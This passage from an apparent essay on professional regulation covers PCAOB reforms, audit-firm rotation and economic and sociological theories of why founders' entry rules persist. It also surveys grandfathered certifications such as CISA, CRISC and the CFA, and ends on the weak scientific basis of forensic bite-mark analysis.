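| Matter | Before 2002 | Under the 2002 act |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing standards | The institute wrote them | The PCAOB writes them and the SEC approves them |
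| Inspection | Firms reviewed one another | PCAOB staff inspect, yearly for firms with more than 100 listed clients and at least every three years for others |
| Discipline | The institute, state boards and the SEC | The PCAOB can also fine or bar firms and individuals |
| Choice of auditor | Usually management in practice | A committee of independent directors |
| Payment | The company | The company |
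| Individual licences | State boards | State boards |

The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five members. Exactly two must be or have been CPAs, so CPAs are in the minority, unlike on Washington State's board of 1949. A CPA can become chair only after at least five years out of practice. Listed companies pay most of the compulsory fee that funds the PCAOB, so it does not depend on the firms it inspects.

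An audit firm may no longer keep a client's books, design its financial computer systems, value its assets, do actuarial work for it or run its internal audit. The ban also covers management and recruitment, investment services, and legal or expert work unrelated to the audit. Most tax advice is still legal if a committee of the client's directors approves it first. The partners who lead and review an audit must hand the work to other partners after five years, but the firm may keep the client.

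The act left much unchanged. Nobody who already held a CPA certificate had to qualify again, and existing firms only had to register. An audit report still gave an opinion with reasonable assurance. After the scandal, auditors had more work, because the act also required them to report on the internal financial controls of larger companies. In 2003 the PCAOB adopted the institute's existing standards as a stopgap, and it did not replace the core statement of an auditor's general responsibilities until 2024.

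### The fight over rotation

If companies had to change audit firms after a set number of years, they would still pay their auditors, but a partner who had to refuse to sign would have less to fear. Suppose an audit earns the firm $2 million a year in profit, and the firm discounts future income at 10 per cent a year. If it expects to keep the client for ever, losing the client costs it about $20 million. Under a ten-year limit, the loss is about $12 million at the start and less than $2 million with one year left. But a firm with one year left has little reason to learn more about the business, and its successor will know less at first and may miss things.

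In 2002 Congress asked only for a study of mandatory audit firm rotation. The Government Accountability Office, which audits and investigates for Congress, reported in 2003 that rotation might not be the most efficient way to strengthen independence. Nearly all the largest audit firms said that a new client's first audit would cost over 20 per cent more than later ones. Most large companies expected the costs of rotation to exceed its benefits. Both groups had an interest in the answer, although the start-up costs are real.

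The PCAOB reopened the question of whether to require companies to change auditors in August 2011, when the hundred largest American companies had kept the same auditor for an average of 28 years. It received more than 600 letters, most of them opposed. In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted by 321 to 62 to forbid the board from requiring rotation. The Senate never took up the bill, but by early 2014 the board had dropped the idea. That year the European Union adopted rules that generally limit an audit firm to ten years with a listed company, but let member states allow up to 20 if the company puts the work out to tender.

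In 2025 the House voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its duties to the SEC, but the provision was removed from the budget bill in the Senate. The board then got new leadership. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB requests feedback on 5 year strategic plan amid leadership changes* covered the first public appearance, in March 2026, of its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, a retired Ernst & Young partner. In July the board published its *Draft 2026-2030 Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives* (2026). A board member said in the *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan* that inspectors would look more at firms' quality control systems and that enforcement staff would concentrate on significant violations.

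The changes are mixed. A stricter standard on how firms control the quality of their own audits is due to take effect on 15 December 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000*). The board has also held its first public consultation on its standard-setting agenda (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*). But in August Cohn reported that the board planned to close the office that represented investors (2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In November the board set up five specialist enforcement units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). Throughout these changes, companies have continued to hire and pay their auditors.

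### Has client-pays locked in?

The limited promise is the easier of the two norms to judge. It dates from the profession's early years, but parts of it gave way under serious pressure. Auditors now attend stock counts and look for fraud, neither of which the Kingston judges required. They still refuse to guarantee the accounts, and that rule seems to have lasted because it still works. A firm that insured investors against every hidden fraud would have to charge for the risk, and might refuse the companies that most needed an audit.

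The rule that the client pays the auditor also dates from the profession's early years. Most listed companies had hired auditors before any federal law required it, and Congress built on the practice when the country had only about 15,000 CPAs. It is less clear that the rule has survived a serious attempt to change it. In 1933 the supporters of government auditors had barely worked out their plan, and they dropped it within one hearing. The Metcalf staff concentrated on standards and inspection, and rotation would have limited how long a firm could audit a client without changing who paid it.

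The best argument that client-pays is locked in starts from how little thought went into the original choice. Private firms then built up the expertise, and lawmakers or standard-setters gave them more to do after each scandal, so replacing them became harder every decade. Most opponents of rotation were audit firms and the companies that hired them, and both stood to lose by it. There does seem to be a feasible alternative. Since 2003 the PCAOB has collected a compulsory fee from listed companies, and a similar fee could pay private auditors chosen by a public body. From 1983 to 2015 the Audit Commission appointed the auditors of English local councils, often from private firms, so outside appointment is at least workable. Nobody has shown that it would serve listed companies better, but if it would, client-pays would be a case of Liebowitz and Margolis's third degree of path dependence.

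Defenders of private hiring have a strong case against state auditors in particular. Carter was right that a firm with long experience of a business knows where that business's accounts go wrong, and a government service would have had to recruit from the same firms at lower pay. Investors can sue a private auditor and clients can leave it, as Andersen's did, whereas a state is harder to sue and does not go out of business. Public bodies can also be influenced. In 2018 prosecutors charged former PCAOB employees and KPMG partners over leaked lists of audits that inspectors planned to examine. The PCAOB's changes of direction since 2025 suggest that a government audit service might also become stricter or laxer with each new administration.

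These are good reasons not to put auditors on the government payroll. They are much weaker reasons against having someone other than the client choose and pay private audit firms. Critics of credit raters, whose fees also come mostly from the companies they rate, have proposed a similar scheme. Congress has never tested such a scheme for company audits, so the claim of lock-in remains plausible but unproven. In a fair test, the PCAOB would assign and pay the auditors of a random tenth of listed companies for some years, much as researchers in Gujarat did with pollution auditors, and compare how many misstatements came to light in each group.

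## Why founders' rules last: explanations from 1945 to 2012

The audit firms that fought rotation had income to protect, as did many of the veterans exempt from the early entry rules. Self-interest is an old explanation for why a profession's early rules survive, but economists and sociologists have proposed several others. The differences matter because each explanation implies a different event that would end such a rule.

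### Income protection and closure

In 1945 Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets published a study of the earnings of American doctors, dentists, lawyers, certified public accountants and consulting engineers. In the chapter *Incomes in the Five Professions*, Friedman and Kuznets (1954) point out that a profession changes size slowly, mainly through new entrants, because trained people seldom leave and outsiders cannot join quickly. If demand for doctors rises, their incomes rise, more young people train, and years later the extra doctors bring incomes back down. A limit on entry prevents that fall, so the people already in the profession keep the higher incomes.

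Such a limit can begin by accident, as it did in medicine. By 1895 practically every American state examined and licensed doctors, but many medical schools gave poor training. In 1904 the American Medical Association set up a council to improve them, and over the following years weak schools closed and the rest raised their entry requirements. The number of medical students fell from about 28,000 in 1904 to under 14,000 in 1920, and the number of doctors per 100,000 people fell from 157 in 1900 to 125 in 1929. Friedman and Kuznets (1954) write in *The Five Professions Studied* that this decline was at first "an unplanned by-product" of the drive for better education.

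By the 1930s the restriction on entry to medicine had become deliberate. Harold Rypins, secretary of New York's board of medical examiners, wrote that "leaders are taking definite steps to cut down the professional class". Around the start of 1935 the council warned schools against admitting more students than they could properly teach. About as many people applied in 1939 as in 1933, but the number accepted fell from 7,543 to 6,219. The reason for keeping a rule can evidently differ from the reason for adopting it.

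Strict training rules could protect either doctors' incomes or the quality of care, so requirements unrelated to skill are better evidence of motive. After Hitler came to power, the number of graduates of foreign medical schools who sat American licensing examinations rose from under 200 a year to more than 2,000 in 1940. Between 31 and 60 per cent failed each year, so states had some reason to demand further training. But of the 33 jurisdictions that recognised foreign medical schools, 20 also required full citizenship, which has no bearing on a doctor's skill.

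High incomes alone are weak evidence that a profession restricts competition. From 1929 to 1934, certified public accountants averaged about $5,300 a year and doctors about $4,100, even though uncertified accountants could compete for the certified accountants' work almost everywhere. Friedman and Kuznets warn that one profession may have to pay more than another to offset its drawbacks or to attract enough people when demand is strong.

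Magali Sarfatti Larson's *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977) widened the meaning of closure by describing a profession as a collective project to turn scarce knowledge into income and social standing. Clients cannot inspect an audit before buying it, so practitioners standardise auditors' training and examinations and give them a common title. They then have to persuade the public or the state to prefer that title to others.

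Founders with this aim have a reason to admit established rivals. On this theory, the waivers of 1880 and 1896 look like concessions made to secure unity, and the examinations that followed protected the value of the status the first members had just received. The theory also explains why newcomers come to defend a rule they once disliked. An English accountant who had served his articles and passed the examinations stood to lose if others were admitted without doing the same.

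Closure theory can explain almost any rule, because it can treat generous admission as a way for founders to build unity and refusal as a way to exclude competitors. It can be tested only where members' incomes and clients' interests conflict, as they did over rules on doctors' citizenship.

### When a standard helps and when it goes too far

Clients can also gain from an entry standard. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) shows why, with used cars as its main example. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer a price based on average quality. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they withdraw, which lowers the average quality and then the price again.

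Leland applied this reasoning to professions in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979). The blog Healthcare Economist sets out the model in its simplest form. Sellers' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Sellers know their own quality, but clients know only the average, so everyone charges the same fee. Better sellers could also earn more in other work. Call the best seller who still finds the fee worthwhile q\*. Everyone below q\* stays as well, so average quality is q\*/2, and the market settles where

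R(q\*) = p(q\*/2, q\*).

Here R(q\*) is what a seller of quality q\* could earn elsewhere, and p is what clients will pay given the average quality and the number of sellers. Sellers better than q\* leave, even though clients might have paid for their higher quality if they could have recognised it.

If the law bars sellers below a minimum quality L, average quality rises to (q\* + L)/2, clients offer more, and some of the better sellers return. Under these assumptions, a low minimum always raises total welfare. As the minimum rises further, the loss from having fewer sellers may outweigh the gain. A standard helps most where clients care a lot about quality, where they buy nearly as much when the price rises, and where good quality is cheap to supply.

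Leland then let the profession choose its own minimum standard and concluded that it would probably be too high, since members gain from scarcity and clients bear the cost. According to the Healthcare Economist's summary, the profession could set the standard too high or too low, but Leland's own abstract mentions only standards that are too high.

Founders usually have an advantage that this model leaves out, because the standard binds newcomers only. Suppose ten founders each have a quality of 50 on a scale of 100 and could earn $40,000 a year in other work. Thirty newcomers might join them:

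- ten weak ones, with a quality of 10, who could earn $20,000 elsewhere;
- ten capable ones, with a quality of 60, who could earn $50,000;
- ten excellent ones, with a quality of 100, who could earn $80,000.

Each auditor serves one client. The client willing to pay the most would pay $59,000 plus $1,000 for every point of average quality, and each client after that would pay $1,000 less than the one before. The fee is the most that the last client served would pay. In thousands of dollars, it equals 60 plus the average quality minus the number of auditors.

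| Pass mark for newcomers | Who works | Average quality | Fee | Total benefit a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Founders, weak and capable newcomers | 40 | $70,000 | $1,435,000 |
| 40 | Founders, capable and excellent newcomers | 70 | $100,000 | $1,735,000 |
| 80 | Founders and excellent newcomers | 75 | $115,000 | $1,290,000 |

The last column gives what the clients would be willing to pay minus what the auditors could earn elsewhere. Without an examination, the excellent newcomers stay away because the fee if they joined would be only $75,000, less than they could earn in other work. A pass mark of 40 removes the weak newcomers, brings in the excellent ones and produces the largest total benefit.

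The founders would nevertheless choose a pass mark of 80, which earns each of them another $15,000 a year. That mark shuts out ten capable people who are better auditors than the founders, and it leaves the total benefit lower than with no examination. If the founders had to sit the same test, they would fail at 80 and would prefer a mark of 40, which they would pass while still earning $100,000. In this example, then, the exemption leads the founders to choose a bad rule instead of the best one. Han and Kleiner later looked for effects of such exemptions in American wage data.

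Closing the profession completely would not suit these founders either. Their fee would be $100,000, because they would lose the excellent newcomers who raise the reputation they all share. These numbers are invented. A young body that needs more members before anyone recognises its title may well prefer an easy test, as the English institute seems to have done in its first years.

Metzger raised one of two objections to the model in a working paper for America's Federal Trade Commission, questioning the assumption that better sellers have more to gain elsewhere. If they have less to gain, perhaps because their skill is of little use in other jobs, a low fee drives out the weakest sellers first. Quality is then not generally too low, and a licence does not always help.

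The other objection is that clients may not benefit from a standard. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) describes a paper co-written by the economist Jonathan Berk, which found that even telling consumers how good practitioners are can leave consumers worse off. Berk argues that prices already allow for charlatans, and that removing them reduces competition and raises prices. Something similar happens in the example above. With no pass mark, clients as a group value their audits at $435,000 more than they pay for them. A pass mark of 40 leaves that figure unchanged, because the higher fee cancels out the whole improvement in quality. A pass mark of 80 reduces it to $190,000. Those who defend a standard as a protection for clients therefore need to show its effect on fees as well as on quality.

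Leland's reasoning also implies that an entry rule can outlast the founders, because the excellent newcomers, once admitted, would also earn more if the next cohort were smaller. An entry rule that lasts for this reason should grow stricter over time, as the doctors' rules did.

### Marks of the founding period

Some features of a profession survive even though they don't obviously benefit anyone. In the essay *Social Structure and Organizations* (1965), the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe compared American industries and found that each one's workforce still reflected the period when the industry arose. Construction, which predates factories, still relied on skilled crafts, while later industries employed more salaried officials and specialists. Later researchers called this effect imprinting.

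Stinchcombe suggested three reasons why an organisation's original form might last. It may still be the most efficient one for the purpose. Tradition, vested interests and a supporting ideology may preserve it. Or the organisation may face so little competition that it does not need to be better than the alternatives.

The English accountants' rules fit the pattern. In 1880 solicitors were the obvious model of a respectable profession and trained under articles, so the new institute demanded five years under articles. However, imprinting describes how rules last more than it explains why, since Stinchcombe's own list of reasons includes efficiency and self-interest alongside habit. The evidence is also biased, because researchers can only examine organisations that survived, and they may mistake one that has changed beyond recognition for a new one.

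Harold Wilensky, another sociologist, was more interested in the order of events. *The Professionalization of Everyone?* (1964) compared the histories of 18 American occupations and found a typical sequence. People begin to do the work full time, someone opens a training school, and the practitioners form an association, which seeks legal protection and eventually adopts a formal code of ethics. Wilensky noticed that newer occupations, eager to gain status quickly, often took these steps out of order.

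The sequence helps explain why founders have so much influence. By the time an association asks for a law, it has already decided who counts as a member, and the legislature tends to start from that list, as Nebraska's did. Wilensky expected the association stage to bring conflict between old hands who had learned on the job and newcomers with formal training. The English members who advertised that they had qualified "by examination" were on the newcomers' side of that conflict.

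Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) replied that no occupation develops alone. Abbott focused on the link between an occupation and its work, which he called jurisdiction. Occupations compete for jurisdiction in the workplace, in public opinion and in law, and when one gains it, another often loses it. In the United States, for example, psychiatrists took over much of the clergy's work of advising people on personal troubles. We can learn little about such a contest from the sequence of schools, associations and codes, because the losers may have had all three.

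Abbott's argument fits the Edinburgh accountants, who organised to defend their bankruptcy work. It also explains why the English institute decided in 1893 to loosen its entry rules while a rival society was growing faster, a decision that is hard to reconcile with a simple theory of closure.

Competition can therefore push entry rules in either direction. When individual outsiders arrive, as the refugee doctors did, members have good reason to tighten the rules. When a rival organisation threatens to take over the work, they may do better to loosen the rules and recruit its members. The outcome depends partly on the law. American doctors had a licence, so a rival society could not simply have set up its own doctors in practice, whereas the English institute had only a title, which did not stop rivals from doing the same work.

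### Increasing returns and their critics

The explanations so far rely on competition, habit or somebody's advantage. Paul David and W. Brian Arthur showed in the 1980s that a rule could last without any of these, if each person who adopts it makes it more attractive to the next. The Pólya urn is a bare version of the process. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), David named three conditions that together tie people to an early choice, and a professional examination can meet all of them:

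- *Technical interrelatedness*: the parts have to fit each other. Textbooks, courses and examination papers cover the same subjects, so a board that changes only the papers leaves its candidates unprepared.
- *Economies of scale*: the system becomes cheaper or more useful as it grows. An accountant with a widely known certificate can look for work in more places.
- *Quasi-irreversible investment*: people cannot recover what they have spent on learning. Someone who has studied four years for one examination gets little back by switching to another.

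Arthur added expectations to the explanation. Students choose the certificate they think employers will want, and employers ask for the one they think most students will hold, so the belief that one certificate will dominate can be enough to make it dominate.

Increasing returns can also destroy founders' rules. From 1917 on, each American state that adopted the accountants' institute's examination made the examination more useful to other states, because states that shared a test could more easily recognise one another's certificates. A larger system with the same advantages of scale eventually replaced the states' separate examinations.

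Liebowitz and Margolis's objection that a lasting choice is often no worse than any attainable alternative has some force here. Suppose changing the syllabus would require each of a profession's 10,000 members to spend $3,000 on retraining, or $30 million in all. If the new syllabus would prevent $2 million of bad audits a year, that benefit is worth $20 million at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year. Keeping the old syllabus is then sensible, even if it looks outdated to an outsider.

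If the new syllabus would prevent $5 million in losses a year, it is worth $50 million and the profession ought to change. But the members would pay the $30 million, while their clients would receive the $50 million. In a market, Liebowitz and Margolis expect somebody to find a way to profit from the difference, and a new certifying body might do so by charging for a better examination. It can try this where the law protects only a title, because it can invent its own, but where the law requires a licence, its graduates cannot work until the legislature agrees. Their objection is therefore weaker for licensed professions than for certified ones.

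### Voting on who may vote

None of these accounts deals with how a professional body changes its membership. If members vote on whom to admit, the people they admit will vote next time. Earlier economists who studied clubs had mostly assumed that one decision on size would not lead to another. Roberts (2015) dropped that assumption in *Dynamic voting in clubs*, first published as a discussion paper in 1999.

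In Roberts's model, people join in a fixed order of seniority, so a club of nine consists of persons 1 to 9. Each period, a majority of the current members chooses the club's size for the next. Roberts assumes that people further down the order always gain more, or lose less, from a larger club than people higher up. He has in mind cases such as the European Union's eastward expansion, where the more easterly countries want it to go further.

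Voters anticipate the later votes that their decision will lead to. Roberts proved that such a club always has a voting equilibrium, in which the member in the middle of the seniority order decides. In a club of nine founders, this is the fifth founder. If they admit ten newcomers, the tenth member, a newcomer, decides. Roberts also proved that a club that starts to grow never shrinks, and that it stops changing after a finite time. Founders who regret an enlargement therefore cannot expect to reverse it.

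Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin extended this reasoning in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012) to arrangements that need not be ordered from smallest to largest. If people care enough about the future, an arrangement is stable when those who hold power under it would not gain by moving to any other stable arrangement. A move to an unstable arrangement does not count, even if it is attractive, because it would only lead to a further change. In one of their examples, a ruling elite would like to share power with the middle class but refuses because the middle class would then give everyone the vote.

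A body that certifies auditors could face the same difficulty. Suppose it has five founders, who are thinking of admitting six engineers. Later it might also admit six members of the public who rely on the audits. The table shows each person's yearly benefit.

| Who belongs | Each founder | Each engineer | Each public member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Founders and engineers | 12 | 8 | 9 |
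| Founders, engineers and public members | 5 | 10 | 14 |

Working backwards solves the problem. If all 17 belong, the engineers and the public members are content, and their 12 votes keep the membership as it is. If only the founders and engineers belong, the six engineers prefer to admit the public members and outvote the five founders. So the founders know that admitting the engineers will bring in the public members a year later.

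If the founders value each year's benefit at 90 per cent of the previous year's, staying alone is worth 10 ÷ 0.1, or 100, to each of them. Admitting the engineers gives each founder 12 in the first year and 5 every year after that, which is worth 12 + 0.9 × 50, or 57, so the founders admit nobody. They would admit the engineers only if they valued next year's benefit at less than two-sevenths of this year's.

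All three groups would be better off if the founders admitted the engineers and the membership then stayed fixed. The founders refuse because the engineers can't make a promise to keep it fixed that they would be able to honor. It would be a mistake to attribute the refusal to snobbery or greed, since the founders need not dislike engineers to make it.

They might find substitutes for one. They could admit only four engineers and keep a majority of five to four, or create a class of non-voting members. They could also require a two-thirds majority for later admissions. Eight of the eleven members would then have to agree, so the six engineers could not on their own admit the public members. The founders would let the engineers in but could keep the public members out for good. This works only if changing the two-thirds rule also takes a two-thirds vote, since otherwise the engineers could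 repeal it first.

The model requires founders to have a lot of foresight, which Puffert thinks people facing something new mostly lack. It also assumes that members control admission, but New York's regents appointed the profession's examiners without belonging to the profession themselves, and Congress put accountants in a minority on the PCAOB without a vote by accountants.

### What would end a founders' rule

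All of these explanations predict that founders' rules last a long time, so the explanations are easier to tell apart by how a rule ends than by how long it lasts.

| What keeps the rule in place | What should end it |
|---|---|
| Members' income | Someone who does not share in that income takes control of entry |
| Clients' need for a sign of quality | Clients find a cheap way to judge the work themselves |
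| Habits of the founding period | Organisations founded later, on other lines, win the clients |
| A settled claim to the work | A rival occupation or a new technology reopens the contest |
| The cost of switching alone | Enough users agree to switch together, or someone pays them to |
| The lack of a better alternative | An alternative appears whose benefits exceed the cost of change |
| Fear of later votes | A guarantee limits the next vote, or an outsider changes who votes |

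Time alone should weaken only some of these causes. A habit may fade as the people who formed it retire, but each new cohort inherits the income from scarcity and the cost of switching. A scandal is not enough by itself either. After Enron's collapse discredited peer review, Congress gave inspection to a new board, as the income explanation would require. But Congress left the client-pays rule in place, perhaps because no member had a worked-out alternative ready.

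Often more than one explanation fits the same outcome, as with the English institute's repeal of its ten-year route in 1904. Admission figures suggest an explanation in the spirit of Roberts's model, which is that the voters had changed and the newer ones disliked the exemption. At the end of 1900, the people admitted over the years without the final examination outnumbered those who had passed it by 185. Nearly 140 a year were then passing, so those who had passed would have overtaken the others in about 1902, and earlier among living members, since the first entrants were older.

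Another reason, based on Abbott's theory, is that after eleven years the exemption may already have brought in most of the rival society's members worth attracting. The council repealed the rule, not the membership at large, so knowing who sat on the council in 1904 would help decide between the two explanations. The voting explanation would be more likely if many council members had entered by examination, and Abbott's if most were still founders.

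## Certificates for safety, security and forensic specialists, 1960 to 2015

The first certificates for specialists in workplace safety, computer auditing and security mostly had no royal charter or statute behind them, unlike the accountants' early titles. Anyone could do the work without a certificate, and employers could ignore it, so the organisers had to persuade people to want a credential that nobody yet recognised. Several of them certified experienced people without an examination for a limited time, as New York had done in 1896.

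### Who skipped the examination

The Electronic Data Processing Auditors Association, now called ISACA, began in Los Angeles in 1969 for people who checked companies' computer systems. Its members published guidance on the work, but they also wanted credibility, and ISACA says its first certificate was a way to gain it. The association introduced the certificate, now called Certified Information Systems Auditor or CISA, in 1978 and let practitioners get it without an examination until June 1979. ISACA's *Making the Mark* describes a postman dragging bags of applications to the office manager's house as the deadline approached. Two-thirds of the applications arrived in the last two days, though ISACA does not give the total.

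According to ISACA's timeline, the first CISA examination was held in 1981, after which more than 200 people received the certificate. All earlier holders had received it without taking an examination.

Quality-system auditors, who check companies' procedures against standards such as ISO 9001, had a similar exemption. Exemplar Global's *Can I be certified without examination, "grandfathered"?* states that the grandfathering period "expired June 1990" and that all applicants must now sit an examination.

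In 1989, several groups of computer security specialists formed a certifying consortium called (ISC)2. ISC2 (2024), as it is now called, dates its first agreed syllabus to 1992 and its main certificate, the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP), to 1994. In an early notice, (ISC)2 offered a "waiver of Formal Examination" to applicants with enough years of experience, for a total of $250. The notice is undated, but it specifies 52 cents in stamps on a two-ounce envelope, the American rate from 1991 to 1994. (ISC)2 also invited people to apply to write examination questions and warned that writers still had to meet the experience requirement to get the waiver. A practitioner with enough experience could therefore help write the examination without having to take it.

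The consortium used an exemption again in 2004 for two advanced certificates, in security architecture and security management. Help Net Security's *(ISC)2 Offers Grandfathering Process For Advanced Architecture And Management Certifications* reports that applicants had to hold the CISSP already and describe their experience in writing. This exemption was safer because (ISC)2 had already checked the applicants, although on a broader and less advanced syllabus.

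The best-documented exemption is the one ISACA offered in 2010 for a new technology risk certificate, Certified in Risk and Information Systems Control (CRISC). According to *ISACA Opens Grandfathering Program for New CRISC Certification* (Lamandé, 2010), applicants needed eight years' experience in computing and business. At least six of those years had to include work across all five of the certificate's subject areas, which ran from identifying risks to maintaining controls, and at least three had to include work on risk itself.

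The offer was due to end in March 2011, but ISACA extended it to 30 June, citing "overwhelming demand" from more than 9,000 applicants. When the offer closed, ISACA (2011) announced that more than 10,000 people held the certificate. ISACA had held the first examination only on 11 June, so nearly all of them must have qualified through the exemption.

Growth then slowed sharply. Help Net Security's *CRISC certification* reported more than 16,000 holders in early 2012, presumably a mix of late-processed exemptions and the first people to pass the examination. About a year later, GoCertify's *ISACA's CRISC Certification Wins Best Professional Certification Award From SC Magazine* put the total at nearly 17,000. The examination had therefore added fewer than 1,000 people in roughly a year, compared with at least 10,000 through the exemption in fifteen months.

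At that point about three in five holders, and perhaps many more, had never sat the examination. By ISACA's later count, more than 46,000 people have obtained CRISC. If 10,000 to 16,000 of them were exempt from the examination, the exempt share has fallen to between 22 and 35 per cent.

Two older certificates are harder to judge. *Certified Internal Auditor*, an encyclopedia entry, dates the first examination for internal auditors, who check their own employer's finances and controls, to 1974. ISHN's *Number of certified safety pros surpasses 10,000* (2001) reported that about 16,700 people had become Certified Safety Professionals in 31 years, out of about 25,000 who had applied to take the test. Neither the date nor the totals show how the earliest holders obtained their certificates. In Canada, Wright's *A Brief History of the Board of Canadian Registered Safety Professionals* (2016) recounts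 that a committee of safety engineers, which began work in 1973, recommended a board that would test people as well as certify them.

### Why organisers wanted holders first

A new certificate faces Arthur's problem of expectations, with students and employers each waiting for the other. Suppose employers start to mention a certificate in job advertisements once 2,000 people hold it. If 200 people a year pass the examination, about as many as became CISAs after the first CISA examination in 1981, reaching 2,000 will take ten years. Few people will study for a test that no employer will ask about for a decade. An exemption from the examination could supply the 2,000 holders in a year.

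ISACA's president, Ken Vander Wal, reasoned similarly in 2011, when he said the number of applicants showed that CRISC was "well on its way to being recognized". Some months before anyone could sit the examination, ISACA was already telling practitioners that employers valued the certificate.

Senior people are especially hard to attract with an examination. A head of security with twenty years' experience has little to gain by passing and could be embarrassed by failing. Yet junior staff look to such people to see which certificates matter. More than 1,200 of the first 16,000 CRISC holders were heads of computing or security, or chief compliance, risk or privacy officers. ISACA might have attracted far fewer of them if an examination had been the only way to qualify.

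Exemptions also bring in fees before an organisation has paid to develop and run a test. That income may have been tempting in 1979, when the foundation attached to ISACA nearly went bankrupt and needed $10,000 from the association. But ISACA credits the foundation's recovery the next year to fundraising and publication sales, so fees from exempt applicants are at most part of the explanation.

The CRISC exemption accepted extra experience in place of an examination, so it wasn't simply a lower standard. The earlier applicants had offered about five more years of work than the three years' relevant experience that, by 2013, was required of candidates who passed the examination. Whether that was a fair exchange depends on how well ISACA checked their claims. Readers of the Shostack + Friends Blog (2010) disagreed about this. One insisted that applicants had to prove their skills. Another had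 interviewed a candidate with a security certificate who had never touched a firewall, and thought hands-on experience was the only true qualification. That complaint applies as much to a badly designed examination as to an exemption.

Once employers do recognise a certificate, it can become close to compulsory. No legislature had required a certificate for the jobs that WeLiveSecurity (2016) counted, but it found 1,998 new listings on one American website that mentioned the CISSP and 1,105 that mentioned the CISA. The writer had held the CISSP for 20 years but thought too many employers demanded it, which shut out people who could do the job.

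Legislatures sometimes write a private certificate into law later. North Carolina General Assembly's *Safety Profession* defines a Certified Safety Professional as someone who has met the education, experience and examination requirements of the Board of Certified Safety Professionals, a private body founded in 1969. The board can therefore change who qualifies for the title under state law, without a legislative vote, by making its examination harder or easier.

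### The analysts who sat their own examination

Financial analysts managed without a full exemption. In 1942 a committee of the New York Society of Security Analysts proposed a professional title for people who assess shares and bonds. Graham (1945) argued in *Should Security Analysts Have a Professional Rating?* that a title would reassure investors, help its holders' careers, and encourage analysts to think of themselves as a profession. In a reply with the same title, Hooper (1945) objected that nobody had asked for a rating, that it would be hard to set up, and that wartime was a bad time to try.

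The first examination for the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) title was held on 15 June 1963, 21 years after the committee's proposal. According to CFA Institute (2023), the 284 candidates included former presidents of the analysts' national federation and well-known authors on investment. They sat the paper at 25 places in the United States and Canada, except for one candidate who took it aboard the liner *Queen Mary*. Hooper, who had opposed the proposal in 1945, passed.

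CFA Institute's *The CFA® Program* reports that 268 people passed, or 94 per cent. The candidates might have been good or the examination easy, and we can't tell which from the pass rate alone. The organisers did make one concession to the first group, who sat a single examination of four and a half hours. It was equivalent to the last of the three levels that the institute introduced the following year, so the group was in effect exempt from the other two. A prominent person could still fail the examination, and 16 candidates failed it.

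The first CFA charter went to George Hansen, a former president of the federation, after he had passed the exam. ASIS International, an association of security managers, also presented its first certificate to a leader, Wayne Hall, its president in 1978. Receiving the first certificate reflects a person's standing, so outsiders need to find out separately whether that person sat a test.

The table compares the CFA with the certificates that offered exemptions.

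| Certificate | Exemption for existing practitioners | Evidence required | Early holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFA, 1963 | From two of the three later levels | Passing one examination | 268 of 284 candidates |
| CISA, 1978 | Until June 1979 | Not given | Exempt total not given; over 200 more after the first examination in 1981 |
| Quality-system auditor | Until June 1990 | Not given | Not given |
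| CISSP, 1994 | Offered in the early 1990s | A minimum number of years' experience | 46 in the first year, by all routes |
| CRISC, 2010 | April 2010 to June 2011 | Eight years' experience in specified areas | Over 10,000 exempt |

Examining the founders seems to greatly reduce the number of early certificate holders. The CFA had 268 holders after its first examination, whereas CRISC had more than 10,000 before most people could have sat its examination. But the CFA soon grew. In 1964, 1,732 people sat its examinations, six times as many as the year before, and the institute now counts more than 200,000 charterholders.

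It is harder to work out how much the examination requirement delayed the analysts. Hooper objected in 1945 to the title itself, and they might have taken just as long to agree on one that required no test. Waiving the examination does not guarantee a quick start either. (ISC)2 had offered a waiver, but ISC2 (2024) records only 46 CISSP holders in the first year.

One success doesn't prove that exemptions are unnecessary. The analysts already had a national federation from which to recruit candidates, and its former presidents were willing to risk their reputations. An occupation without such leaders may find it harder to start with a test. Other certificates may also have required an examination, attracted no candidates and left few records. But the CFA shows that senior practitioners will sometimes agree to be tested, so a body that wants to exempt them should give a reason beyond their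 seniority.

### Bite marks and the authority of a certificate

In all these cases, the main doubt is whether the first holders were competent. Forensic bite-mark analysis raises a more serious problem, because a dentist could meet every requirement for a certificate and still use a method that does not work.

Dentists have long identified bodies by comparing teeth with dental records. In bite-mark analysis, a dentist compares a suspect's teeth with an injury on a victim's skin, which is much harder because skin stretches, swells and heals. In *People v. Marx* (1975), a California appeals court upheld a homicide conviction that relied on bite-mark evidence from three dentists. The judges conceded that there was no established science of identifying people from bite marks, but thought that the dentists had applied accepted techniques to a new problem.

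The following year, dentists from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences founded the American Board of Forensic Odontology. The board certified dentists for forensic work in general, which included both identifying the dead and analyzing bite marks. A dentist could therefore earn a deserved reputation for identifying the dead and rely on it when testifying about bite marks. A juror who heard that a witness was board-certified had no easy way to separate the two kinds of work.

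In 1992 an Arizona jury convicted Ray Krone of murder after Raymond Rawson, a board-certified dentist, testified that Krone's teeth matched marks on the victim. Krone won a new trial, but a second jury also convicted him. In 2002 DNA evidence pointed to another man, and Krone was released after ten years in prison. One wrongful conviction cannot establish an error rate, but this one shows that a certified expert could be confident and wrong, and that a retrial could fail to correct the mistake.

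The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, found in their 2009 report *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* that there was no scientific basis for identifying one person as the only possible source of a bite mark. Nobody had established that each person's teeth are unique, or that skin would record and keep the distinctive details if they were. The report did accept that a comparison might sometimes reliably rule a suspect out, for example if the mark showed a gap where the suspect had a tooth.

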